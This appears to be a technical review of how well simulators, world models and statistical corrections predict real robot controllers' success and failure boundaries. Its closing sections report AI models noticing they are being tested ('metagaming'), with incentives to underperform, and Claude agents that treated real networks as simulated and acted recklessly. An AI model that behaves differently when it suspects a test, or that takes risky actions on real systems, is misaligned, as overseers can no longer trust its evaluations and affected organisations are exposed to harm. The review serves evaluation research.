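| Layout | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Wording | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| New objects | 0.50 | – | 0.70 |
| Mean Spearman | 0.575 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Mean Pearson | 0.725 | 0.402 | 0.785 |
| Mean MMRV | 0.060 | 0.128 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER had no test with new objects and lacked two of the nine tasks, so its averages cover fewer tasks and types of change. On the three types of change that all the simulators share, the ranking is the same, with means of 0.70 for REALM, 0.60 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER.

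The researchers also compared how much harm each change did. For each controller, they scored the least harmful change 0 and the most harmful 1, and placed the others in between according to success rate. They then averaged each change's scores over the controllers.

| | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
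| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | – |

On the real robot, new objects did the most harm and changes of appearance the least. REALM ranked all the changes in the same order but exaggerated the effect of wording. In VLA-Arena, a new layout did the most harm and new objects did fairly little, so a developer who relied on it would work on the wrong weakness. SIMPLER greatly exaggerated the effect of appearance. Its figure for layout looks almost exactly right, but only because its scale covers just three changes. Rescaling the real averages to those three gives about 0 for appearance, 0.35 for wording and 1 for layout.

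The tests differed across the three simulators. Each used its own set of new objects, and the researchers changed REALM's layout test, which had originally moved only the objects around the one to be picked up. To see how much the choice of object matters, they replaced the banana in one REALM task with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber. This changed the success rates but not the ranking of the controllers. They concluded that the quality of the simulator matters more than the exact object, though they tested this on only one task in one simulator.

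### How much five controllers can show

Five controllers can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those give a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more with any fixed ranking. A simulator that ordered the controllers at random would therefore reach 0.7 about 12 percent of the time. Averaging over four types of change helps less than it would if the four rankings were independent, which they aren't. REALM put the controllers in the same order under three of the four.

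The real rankings are uncertain too. Each combination of controller, task and change had only five real rollouts, which makes 45 per controller and type of change. The standard error is up to about 7 percentage points for a success rate and up to about 10 for the difference between two controllers. Controllers that differ by less than that could easily switch order if the experiment were repeated.

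REALM's lead over VLA-Arena is therefore weak evidence that REALM is the better simulator. The lead comes entirely from changes of appearance, and without them VLA-Arena averages 0.77 and REALM 0.73. In each simulator, the top-ranked controller was also the best on the real system under three of the four types of change, so either would have worked equally well for choosing the best controller. The case against SIMPLER is somewhat stronger, since it has the worst average on all three measures. The researchers warn against treating their results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

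They also report that simulators which rank controllers well tend to get the pattern of failures right. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three simulators, which would fall in the expected order by chance one time in six.

### Training the controller on the simulator's images

A controller trained only on real images may fail in a simulator only because the simulated images look unfamiliar. To reduce this effect, the researchers briefly trained the five controllers on demonstrations recorded in REALM, then compared their new simulated results with their real ones. With ten demonstrations per task, the mean Spearman correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875, the MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015, and the average error in the harm scores fell from 0.110 to 0.041.

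Five demonstrations were enough to help. With 20, the pattern of harm matched reality worse than with no extra training, probably because the controllers had begun to memorise the simulated tasks and stopped reacting to changes such as new wording. A tester therefore needs real trials to find the right amount of training. The researchers compared the amounts on the same real data they used to report the improvement, so ten demonstrations may not be best for other controllers or tasks.

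The extra training improved the agreement between simulation and reality, but it didn't always make the controllers better at the simulated tasks. Some of the π models became worse at stacking a cube. After the training, the controller in the simulator also no longer has the same weights as the one on the robot. This may not matter for ranking controllers if all of them receive the same treatment, but it is a weakness when mapping one controller's envelope, because the map then describes a slightly different controller.

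### Simulators built from video scans

*POLARIS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of extra training in simulated copies of particular rooms. A user films the scene for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into a three-dimensional copy that the robot's cameras can view from any angle. Building a scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. SIMPLER's photographic backgrounds don't work with a camera mounted on the robot's moving wrist, which most recent models of this kind use. This may partly explain SIMPLER's poor results in the comparison of three simulators.

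Jain and colleagues tested five controllers in six scenes, with 20 real rollouts of each controller in each scene, or 600 in total. They scored partial progress as well as complete success. The average Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.83. Their 2025 preprint, *PolaRiS*, had reported 0.9 with four controllers. The published version added a fifth, an early checkpoint of π0, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the rollouts.

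For a single scene with five controllers, the approximate 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.83 runs from −0.2 to 0.99. Using six scenes narrows the interval, but less than using six different sets of controllers would. Jain and colleagues report a lowest single-scene correlation of 0.81, but they calculated it without resampling, so it isn't directly comparable with the average.

The extra training used about 350 demonstrations from 15 other scenes, so the controllers had never seen the test scenes or tasks in simulation. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the controllers accurately. Other methods did worse. On LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, nearly all the controllers scored between 90 and 95 percent, although some were good and others poor on the real robot. Habitat had the same problem with its original settings, because good and bad controllers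 can't be told apart if they all succeed in simulation.

Jain and colleagues also varied the simulated friction and mass by 20 percent and the arm's control settings by 10 percent. The correlation stayed at 0.76 or higher, but every controller's score fell. They say the simulator ranks controllers well but could match their absolute performance much better.

Agreement can look even better when the real data come from a large shared test. PolaRiS scores have a correlation of 0.98 with those from RoboArena, a project that tests controllers on real robots at many sites. Only four of the five controllers had RoboArena scores, however. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 between its simulated results and 752 real picking trials from RoboArena. Its results for opening and closing tasks were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials. These comparisons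 use averages over different scenes rather than paired trials, so they provide little information about any particular condition.

### Whether learned world models reproduce the boundary

A world model is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will see after each action. A tester can run a controller inside one instead of writing a physics simulator. In October 2026, *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues) tested whether seven world models reproduce the way controllers fail, including the conditions at which success turns into failure. It comes closer than any other study in this area to checking an operating envelope.

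They moved, turned or resized an object in small steps in an ordinary simulator and ran the controller ten times at each step. They kept each pair of neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 points. They then measured the rates again with new random seeds, because part of the difference in pairs chosen this way is due to luck. Finally, they ran the same controller in every world model, ten times on each side of the boundary between the two steps.

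On the 60 pairs from RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, the best world model for each kind of change correctly identified the less reliable side in 69 percent of pairs for position, 59 percent for orientation and 76 percent for size. Repeating the runs in RoboTwin itself was correct for 95 to 100 percent of pairs. The world models also made the change in success rate across the boundary look much too small, understating it in 400 of 420 comparisons (95 percent).

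On the real system, one controller's success at handling a bottle fell from 100 percent to zero when the bottle was rotated another 20 degrees. Four of the seven world models showed an improvement, one showed no change, and two showed a drop of only 20 percentage points, so a map made with any of them would have missed the boundary.

At least for these seven world models, being good at ranking controllers didn't mean being good at locating a boundary. DW05 ranked controllers best, with a correlation of 0.597 with their order of success in RoboTwin's own runs, compared with 0.260 for the next best model. But it was the worst of the seven at finding the less reliable side for changes in size, and the second worst for changes in position and orientation.

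World models could also mislead someone trying to repair a controller. In one block-sorting task, 66 percent of RoboTwin runs failed when the robot tried to grasp the smallest block. In a world model called DreamDojo, 6 percent failed at that step, while 46 percent failed when the robot put a block down.

Zhang and colleagues used a real humanoid robot to check the kinds and stages of failure, but their boundary tests compare world models only with conventional simulators. The same design would work on a real machine, using pairs of conditions with one on each side of the simulated boundary. If the true success rate fell from 90 to 40 percent across a pair, ten real rollouts of each condition would show a drop about 99 percent of the time. If it fell only from 90 to 70 percent, they would show no drop about one time in five.

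## Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

In the drawer tests, the simulated success rates for opening a drawer were well below the real ones. A tester can estimate this kind of error by running one controller in paired real and simulated trials, then subtract it from the success rate in a much larger set of simulated trials. The corrected rate can be more precise than one based on the real trials alone.

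### The corrected estimate

Suppose a tester draws 2,050 conditions and runs a controller in simulation under all of them. The tester then picks 50 of them at random and repeats those on the real robot, with these results:

| | Simulated run succeeds | Simulated run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real run succeeds | 32 | 1 |
| Real run fails | 8 | 9 |

In these 50 conditions the controller succeeds 80 percent of the time in simulation and 66 percent in reality, so simulation overestimates the success rate by 14 percentage points. If the simulated success rate in the other 2,000 conditions is 78 percent, the corrected estimate is 78 − 14 = 64 percent.

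In general, let Yᵢ and Zᵢ be the real and simulated outcomes of paired trial i, and let Z′ⱼ be the outcome of extra simulated run j. With n pairs and N extra runs, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ Z′ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Zᵢ).

The estimator's expected value is E[Z] + E[Y] − E[Z] = E[Y], the true success rate. The simulator's average cancels, so the estimator is unbiased however bad the simulator is. If every simulated run succeeds, for example, the estimate is the average of the real trials.

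The cancellation requires the paired and extra conditions to come from the same distribution, the one the tester wants to know about. Suppose half of all conditions are hard, and the simulator's results are accurate in the easy ones but 30 points too high in the hard ones. A tester who runs real trials only in easy conditions will measure no error, and the estimate will be 15 points too high. The tester can avoid this by drawing all the conditions first and then choosing at random which ones to run as real trials, as in the example.

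Statisticians call Z a control variate, meaning a quantity that varies with the one of interest but is easier to obtain. When Z is a model's prediction, the method is called prediction-powered inference. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that the formula is the same as the difference estimator from survey sampling.

### What the simulated runs are worth

The estimate is unbiased, but it can still be less precise than the real trials alone, because a poor simulator adds noise. The tester can limit this by giving the simulator a weight b:

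(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − bZᵢ) + (b/N) Σ Z′ⱼ.

This is unbiased for any b fixed in advance. Setting b to 0 ignores the simulator, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula. The variance is

(1/n)[Var(Y) − 2b Cov(Y, Z) + b² Var(Z)] + (b²/N) Var(Z).

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best weight,

b = N/(N + n) × Cov(Y, Z)/Var(Z),

and putting this back into the variance gives

(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² N/(N + n)),

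where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes. With plentiful simulated runs, N/(N + n) is close to 1, so n paired trials are worth about n/(1 − ρ²) real ones.

In the example, ρ is about 0.6, so with unlimited simulated runs the 50 paired trials would be worth 50/(1 − 0.36) = 78 real trials, and the standard error would fall from 6.7 points to 5.4. With 500 extra runs the pairs are already worth 74 real trials, so more runs would hardly help. A better simulator would help much more. At a correlation of 0.9, the same 50 pairs would be worth up to 263 real trials, compared with 55 at a correlation of 0.3.

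The weight b also matters. If Y and Z have equal variances and b is 1, the simulator helps only when ρ is above 0.5. If ρ is 0.4, the 50 pairs give about the same precision as 42 real trials without the simulator, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

The tester has to estimate the best weight from the same few pairs, which adds error. Mani and colleagues calculated when this error outweighs the benefit of the simulated runs. If outcomes are normally distributed and simulated runs are unlimited, the simulated runs help only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.35 for ten. They also found that using the same pairs to choose the weight and compute the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the pairs into halves and using each half to set the weight for the other avoids this, but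 raises the threshold for 50 pairs to 0.21.

### Correlation for one controller

The correlation here is across conditions for a single controller, and it measures whether the real robot tends to fail in the same conditions as the simulated one. The correlations used to judge simulators in the previous section were across controllers, and a high correlation of one kind doesn't imply a high correlation of the other. A simulator could give six controllers the right average success rates and still make each of them fail in the wrong conditions. Its correlation across controllers would be 1, but it might not improve the estimate of any one controller's success rate.

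More simulated runs make the averages steadier, which helps when comparing controllers. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports that the correlation with real success rates became more stable with 200 simulated starts. But extra unpaired runs don't make the simulator better at predicting which real runs fail.

Chance also limits the correlation for one controller. If a controller with some randomness succeeds 70 percent of the time from every start, even a perfect simulator can't predict which real runs will fail, so the correlation is zero.

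### A robot arm and 120 objects

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the correction to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They call the method SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. For the extra simulated runs, they used up to 2,100 other models from an online collection.

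The researchers trained the first controller only to put a tomato on a plate, then tested it on the other objects. To reduce the effect of chance, they averaged five real rollouts per object and compared that average with the average of 100 simulated ones. They gave partial credit, for example when the controller grasped an object but didn't release it in the right place. Each analysis used paired real and simulated results for 60 randomly selected objects, and the researchers repeated it for 100 such selections.

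The second controller was π0, a vision-language-action model given extra training on seven objects. Here each pair was one object at one start position. The researchers analysed the results with and without the hardest of the four positions.

| Controller | Pairs | Extra simulated evaluations | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller | 60 | 700 | 0.70 | Over 25% |
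| π0, four start positions | 60 | 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 60 | 2,100 | −0.05 | None |

For the tomato controller, the 90 percent interval for the average score narrowed by 14 percent, from 0.187 to 0.16. If width depended only on variance, it would have narrowed by about 28 percent, because the real scores had a variance of 0.104 and the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.054. SureSim probably gains less because its intervals carry a guarantee for small samples and have to allow for a wider range of possible values than the scores alone would need.

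The two π0 results suggest that the correlation came from the fourth position, which was harder both in simulation and in reality. Within the three easier positions, the simulator couldn't predict the few real failures. A tester could therefore have got part of the same gain without a simulator by dividing the real trials evenly among the four positions.

The extra objects didn't come from the same collection as the real ones. With four positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. Its real average was 0.825, so the correction lowers the estimate to about 0.78. This improves the estimate if the larger collection represents the objects the robot will meet, but makes it worse if the models in that collection are merely harder to grasp. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume both sets came from the same distribution, because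 no large collection of real objects with matching models exists. The number of trials saved is based on the interval's width, so it doesn't show whether the interval contains the true average.

### Cars and a four-legged robot

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the weighted version to self-driving cars in *Sim2Val*. Their simulator reconstructs recorded drives, so each real drive can be paired with a simulated one. To estimate the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, they used 138 pairs and 781 extra simulated drives. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9 percent. Reaching the same variance with real drives alone would have taken 807 of them.

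With a correlation that high, each simulated drive adds almost as much information as a real one, so the estimate can't be more precise than one from 138 + 781 = 919 real drives. More simulated drives would have helped here, unlike in the example with a correlation of 0.6. The correlation is probably so high because the recording already fixes much of what varies between drives, such as where the other cars were.

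The same method barely helped for a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed velocity commands in 200 paired trials and 400 extra simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3 percent.

They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. Its predictions had a 0.62 correlation with the real errors, probably more because of the command than the simulator. Their best version, which used 40 pairs for training, had 6 percent lower variance than real trials alone.

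Luo and colleagues write that achieving this 6 percent reduction in variance without simulation would have taken 38 percent more real tests. That figure is too high, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so the reduction would take only about 6 percent more. They get 38 percent by calculating that 145 pairs replace 200 real trials, but this leaves out the 50 pairs used to train the network. With those included, 195 pairs replace 200 real trials, a saving of five.

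Pairing can also be impractical, because the tester has to reproduce the starting conditions of each real trial in the simulator. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, replaced the paired simulation with a learned prediction. For a robot that stacks blocks, they trained a network to predict success from a photograph of the starting layout, first on 5,000 simulated rollouts of a different controller and then on real rollouts. They averaged its predictions over 200 photographs of layouts the robot never attempted, then corrected the average using real rollouts held out from training. The corrected estimate had a lower variance than an estimate from the 100 real rollouts alone. In a driving test, data from the United States reduced the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15 to 20 percent, equivalent to running 18 to 25 percent more trials. The training data can come from anywhere,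 but the layouts and drives used in the final estimate still have to come from the intended conditions.

### Intervals that allow early stopping

A tester may want to look at the results after every real trial and stop once the interval is narrow enough. Ordinary binomial intervals aren't valid under this procedure because they assume the number of trials is fixed in advance. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, describe intervals that remain valid no matter when the tester stops.

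The method treats each possible success rate as a claim to bet against. For a claimed rate c, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Before each real trial the gambler chooses a stake λ, and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, multiplies the money by

1 + λ(y − c).

If c is the true rate, the bet is fair and, by Ville's inequality, the money has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester rejects c if the money reaches 20. The rates that are not rejected form a 95 percent interval, and the tester can check the results early without invalidating it, because the inequality covers all times at once.

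The simulator only helps to choose the stake. If it predicts a mean m and variance v, the stake against a claimed mean c is (m − c)/(v + (m − c)²), with a cap so that the gambler can't lose everything. Suppose the simulator predicts 90 percent success, so v = 0.09, and the claim is 50 percent. The stake is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, so each success multiplies the money by 1.8 and each failure by 0.2. Six successes in a row multiply the money by about 34, which is enough to rule out the claim. If the simulator had predicted 10 percent, the stake would be −1.6 and each success would cut the money to a fifth. The claim would then take much longer to rule out, so the interval would be wider but still valid.

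This method doesn't need paired trials. It can also use many simulators at once, giving more weight to those that have predicted the real outcomes best so far.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, tested the method on artificial data and on results from a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot with an arm. Its intervals were on average 51.6 percent narrower than those of nine other methods, which did not include SureSim. Testers most need narrower intervals when they have few real trials, but the reduction was only about 10 percent with ten trials or fewer and 32 percent with 30 or fewer.

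For the four-legged and wheeled robots, the "simulators" were lists of made-up distributions with different means and variances. Those results show that the betting works well when one of the guessed distributions is close to the real one, but they aren't evidence about physics simulation. For the humanoid, three versions of a physics simulator did about as well as the much longer lists.

The guarantee matters because the control-variate intervals of Luo and colleagues lack one for small samples. Badithela and colleagues tested those intervals on artificial data with 100 pairs and a known true mean. At some confidence levels, the intervals missed the true mean more often than the stated level allows, and adding simulated data made this worse.

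### Failures the real trials never met

None of these methods can correct an error that doesn't appear in the real trials. Suppose a robot drops every wet object, 5 percent of objects are wet, and the simulator doesn't model water. About 8 percent of the time, a set of fifty paired trials will include no wet objects. If the robot handles everything else, the real and simulated runs will then agree in every trial, and the corrected failure rate will be zero. The estimate is still unbiased, because sets with several wet objects will overestimate the failure rate, but these errors average out only over many sets, and a tester usually runs just one.

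After 50 real trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8 percent. A method that is valid for every simulator can't lower this bound, even with a million simulated successes, because all the remaining failures could be ones that don't occur in the simulator. The figure of 78 equivalent trials describes the precision of an average, so it doesn't apply to claims about rare failures. Luo and colleagues leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work.

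The correction also applies only to the mix of conditions that the tester sampled. If all the paired drives were in dry weather, adding simulated drives in rain would apply the dry-weather correction to rain, where the simulator's error may be quite different. Luo and colleagues note that real test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations. Reweighting can correct for this only in conditions that have some real trials.

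A few real trials can correct a simulated map only to a limited extent. Fifty pairs of real and simulated trials spread over ten regions leave five in each, which for most purposes is too few to estimate a separate correction for each region. One correction for the whole map would give the right average but could leave the boundary in the wrong place if the simulator is too optimistic on one side and too pessimistic on the other. A tester who cares about a particular part of the boundary therefore has to run the real trials there and report the result for that region only.

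## From toy tasks to foundation models

A tester can map a pendulum controller by varying a few conditions, such as the start angle, the mass and the delay. A foundation model that controls a robot takes in camera images and a written instruction, which can differ in more ways than a short list can cover. A 256 by 256 pixel colour image contains 196,608 numbers. Changing them independently would produce noise rather than scenes, so testers vary what the camera sees, such as the lighting, the objects and the table. The map covers only the differences that the testers thought of.

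A foundation model's training range is also hard to state, whereas the range for a pendulum's mass is just a minimum and a maximum. In *CogACT2*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) started from a vision-language model that already had its own training data. They then trained a vision-language-action model on 2.5 million robot episodes from eight collections, videos of human hands, and robot motions computed for 24 million still images. A list of sources doesn't give the range of camera angles or cup positions, so a tester often can't tell whether a test condition lies inside the training range.

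Changing the instruction can also change the task. If "pick up the soup" becomes "pick up the sauce", the start state stays the same but the test for success has to change. If it becomes "grab the soup", the robot should do what it did before. A map therefore needs to include the instruction as one of its conditions, with a success test that matches each instruction.

### High scores on a familiar benchmark

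LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which good and poor controllers got similar scores in the PolaRiS study, has 40 tabletop tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Developers train and test models on the same tasks, with objects starting in almost the same places. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspected that models could score above 90 percent by repeating memorised movements. They tested the vision-language-action models OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 after changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings.

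Changes of position and task reduced success the most, often to zero. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded in 38 percent of runs and the other two models never did. Zhou and colleagues came closest to locating a boundary when they moved an object away from its usual place in small steps. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the object was moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units.

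Individual runs suggest why. The instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When a can of soup replaced the bottle, the robot picked up the soup. When the bottle was removed, the robot grasped at the empty spot. When random letters replaced the instruction, the robot made nearly the same movements.

The random letters are more informative than a reworded instruction, because only an instruction that should change the robot's behaviour can show whether the model is ignoring instructions. Rewording leaves the task the same, so a model that ignored the instruction would also do well. The 95.5 percent success rate that Liang and colleagues list for π0.5 with reworded instructions therefore doesn't show that the model understands them.

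### Cameras, arm poses and ignored instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows the average drop in success across all ten models and the success rates of two of them.

| Change | Average drop (points) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera position | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
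| Image noise | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

When the main camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a second camera on the robot's wrist succeeded in 59.7 percent of runs, compared with 16.8 percent for the version without one. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell to almost zero, but three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of runs when only the main camera's images were replaced. This reliance on the wrist camera probably explains why lighting had little effect on these models, because the view from the wrist changes less when the light does.

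Fei and colleagues tested whether the models used the instruction by leaving it blank, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often fetched the original object. They conclude that the models tend to ignore language.

OpenVLA-OFT probably does not ignore instructions completely. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added distracting text to the instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4 percent of its normal success. Five of the seven models in the study kept about 60 percent or more at every strength of distraction. A model that ignored the text completely would not have been affected. OpenVLA-OFT may make little use of an instruction's meaning and still fail when the text looks unlike anything in its training.

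Chen and colleagues tested seven models under 22 disturbances at three strengths, in 93,800 runs. The models succeeded in 79 to 97 percent of runs without disturbances and 40 to 63 percent of runs with disturbances. Without disturbances, AVA-VLA succeeded in 95 percent of runs and CogACT in 94, a difference that could easily be due to chance because each model had only 200 such runs. With disturbances, CogACT succeeded in 58 percent and AVA-VLA in 50.

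Varying the strength of a disturbance can also expose problems with the test. Under slight, medium and strong motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5, 28.6 and 2.2 percent of its normal success rate, as expected if blur were the cause. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68 percent at every strength. Perhaps even slight blur lowers its success rate as much as strong blur does, but something else in the disturbed runs might also have lowered it. Running the same software with the blur set to zero would distinguish these explanations.

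### What newer models have fixed

Models have improved quickly on some of these changes. CogACT2, trained further on LIBERO's ordinary demonstrations, succeeds in 94.6 percent of LIBERO-Plus runs. It succeeds in 91.1 percent when the camera moves and 93.0 percent when the arm starts in a different pose, the two changes under which π0 rarely succeeded. The 2025 results therefore don't establish a general limit of vision-language-action models.

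The same model succeeds in 98.9 percent of LIBERO-PRO runs with reworded instructions and 87.7 percent with altered objects, but only 32.7 percent with moved objects and 33.5 percent with changed tasks. The average of the four, 63.2 percent, is the highest in Liang and colleagues' comparison, but it differs from each of the four rates by more than 24 percentage points.

Averages also depend on which changes a developer includes. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports 45.0 percent on LIBERO-PRO, but only for the two hardest changes, moved objects and changed tasks. CogACT2 averages 33.1 percent on those two, and its overall score of 63.2 percent is higher because it includes easier changes.

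Even that comparison is uncertain, because published results for the same model can differ. For π0.5, the results in *Video Prediction Policy 2* average about 21 percent with moved objects and 1 percent with changed tasks, while Liang and colleagues list 28.2 and 25.3 percent. The two sources give almost identical results for another model, X-VLA, so they probably used different versions of π0.5 or ran it differently. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists two LIBERO-Plus results for π0, a published score of 53.6 percent and a rerun score of 69.4 percent. With a moved camera, the published score was 13.8 percent and the rerun score was 61.0 percent. A tester mapping a controller therefore has to specify its weights, extra training and settings as well as its name.

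Developers can now see which changes a benchmark tests before they design a model. Liang and colleagues write that they tailored none of their initial training data to the benchmarks. But a developer can also fit a model to LIBERO-Plus by choosing the design that scores best on its seven changes, which makes success on them weaker evidence that the model would handle a different change. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports a 51 percent average on LIBERO-PRO and rightly treats it as a test of robustness to the listed changes, not as evidence that the model would work in other environments or on other robots.

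### One model in two simulators

The tests on LIBERO and its variants all used the same simulator. In *ROBOGATE* (2026), Azuki Kim, who developed the RoboGate testing tool, tested the 3-billion-parameter model GR00T N1.6 in two simulators. After extra training on one group of LIBERO tasks, the model succeeded in 97.65 percent of test runs on them. With the same weights, it failed in all 68 of RoboGate's scenes in the second simulator, Isaac Sim.

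If the runs were independent, zero successes in 68 put the true success rate below 4.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the drop isn't due to chance. The developer attributes the drop to differences between the simulators and concludes that academic benchmarks don't predict readiness for industrial use.

The other results make the cause hard to identify. The developer tested seven models, counting GR00T N1.6 twice, with and without the extra training. None of them succeeded even once, including in the 20 nominal scenes, which had standard objects, standard lighting and central placement. Every model may transfer badly, but a fault in the connection between the models and the simulator could produce the same result. The developer suspects one such fault, a mismatch in the scale of actions, for SmolVLA, which collided with something in 66 of the 68 scenes.

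Kim takes a scripted controller's success in all 68 scenes as evidence that the software worked, but the script calculates joint angles for a given hand position and doesn't need camera images. The learned models received a screen capture from the simulator, and a separate program scaled their outputs and converted them into joint movements. A badly framed image or a wrong scale could make all the learned models miss without affecting the script. The retrained GR00T model uses images from a front camera and a wrist camera, but the developer's description of the Isaac Sim setup mentions only one camera. Fei and colleagues' results show how much a wrist camera can matter.

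The developer also contradicts the claim that conditions were matched, first writing that the environment, camera, language and initial conditions are the same in both simulators, but later listing different objects, tables, camera placements, layouts, lighting and physics. Any one of these differences might be enough to cause the failure. Moving the camera within LIBERO's own simulator cut π0's success rate from 94 to 16 percent.

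The experiment therefore shows that this model, connected in this way, failed to transfer to these scenes, but it doesn't isolate the cause. A few cheap checks would narrow it down:

- Send recorded LIBERO images through RoboGate's software and check that the model produces the same commands as before.
- Replay recorded commands and check that the arm follows the same path.
- Rebuild one LIBERO scene in Isaac Sim with the same objects and cameras, then introduce the differences one at a time.

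If the model succeeded in the rebuilt scene and failed once the camera moved, the camera would be the likely cause. If it failed in the rebuilt scene even though the first two checks had passed, the physics or the appearance of the images would be the most likely cause.

RoboGate also gives each model a "Confidence Score" out of 100, and the retrained GR00T model scored 49 despite never succeeding. The score includes 25 points for avoiding collisions and up to 20 for a run time close to the script's. The model's runs ended after an average of 2.2 seconds, when the gripper had closed on nothing. A reader who saw only this score might think the model was halfway to being usable.

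### Models that notice they are being tested

A language-model agent acts by writing text and using software tools. Its input can contain clues that someone is testing it, such as an implausible story or a file that looks like part of a grading program. A pendulum controller receives only an angle and a velocity, which contain no such clues.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a stage of training meant to improve the capabilities of o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. But "metagaming", their broader term for reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario,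 increased on both kinds of test.

One experiment compared two nearly identical scenarios. In the first, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. In the second, scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment. Signs of evaluation awareness increased over training only in the first scenario, so they depend on what is at stake and not just on whether the scenario looks like a test.

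We can map an agent's suspicion that it is being tested like any other condition. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and 6 percent when it doesn't. If it never suspects a test in deployment, its rate of misbehavior there is 6 percent. If it suspects a test in 20 percent of test runs, the measured rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5 percent, which is close to the deployment rate. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of them, the measured rate is 1.5 percent, a quarter of the deployment rate.

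Reweighting could correct for this if testers could tell when a model was suspicious, but they see only what it writes. In a scenario that gives the model a reason to falsify records, later training cut written metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of runs and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The researchers can't yet say whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Comparing runs with and without written suspicion is also unreliable, because the scenarios that make a model suspicious may be the ones that most tempt it to misbehave.

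Suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour. In several scenarios, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose as metagaming became more common. Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use, though rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable with each other or with o3's results.

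### Agents that treated real systems as simulated

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

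The testers' record of the conditions was therefore wrong, since it listed no internet connection. The statement about the simulation was also a condition. An action that is harmless in a simulated network can do damage in a real one, so a model that treats the statement as true may take risks it would otherwise avoid. These runs don't show how often the same models would act this way if the instructions described the systems as real. Testers could find out by running the same tasks in a secure simulation with and without the statement.

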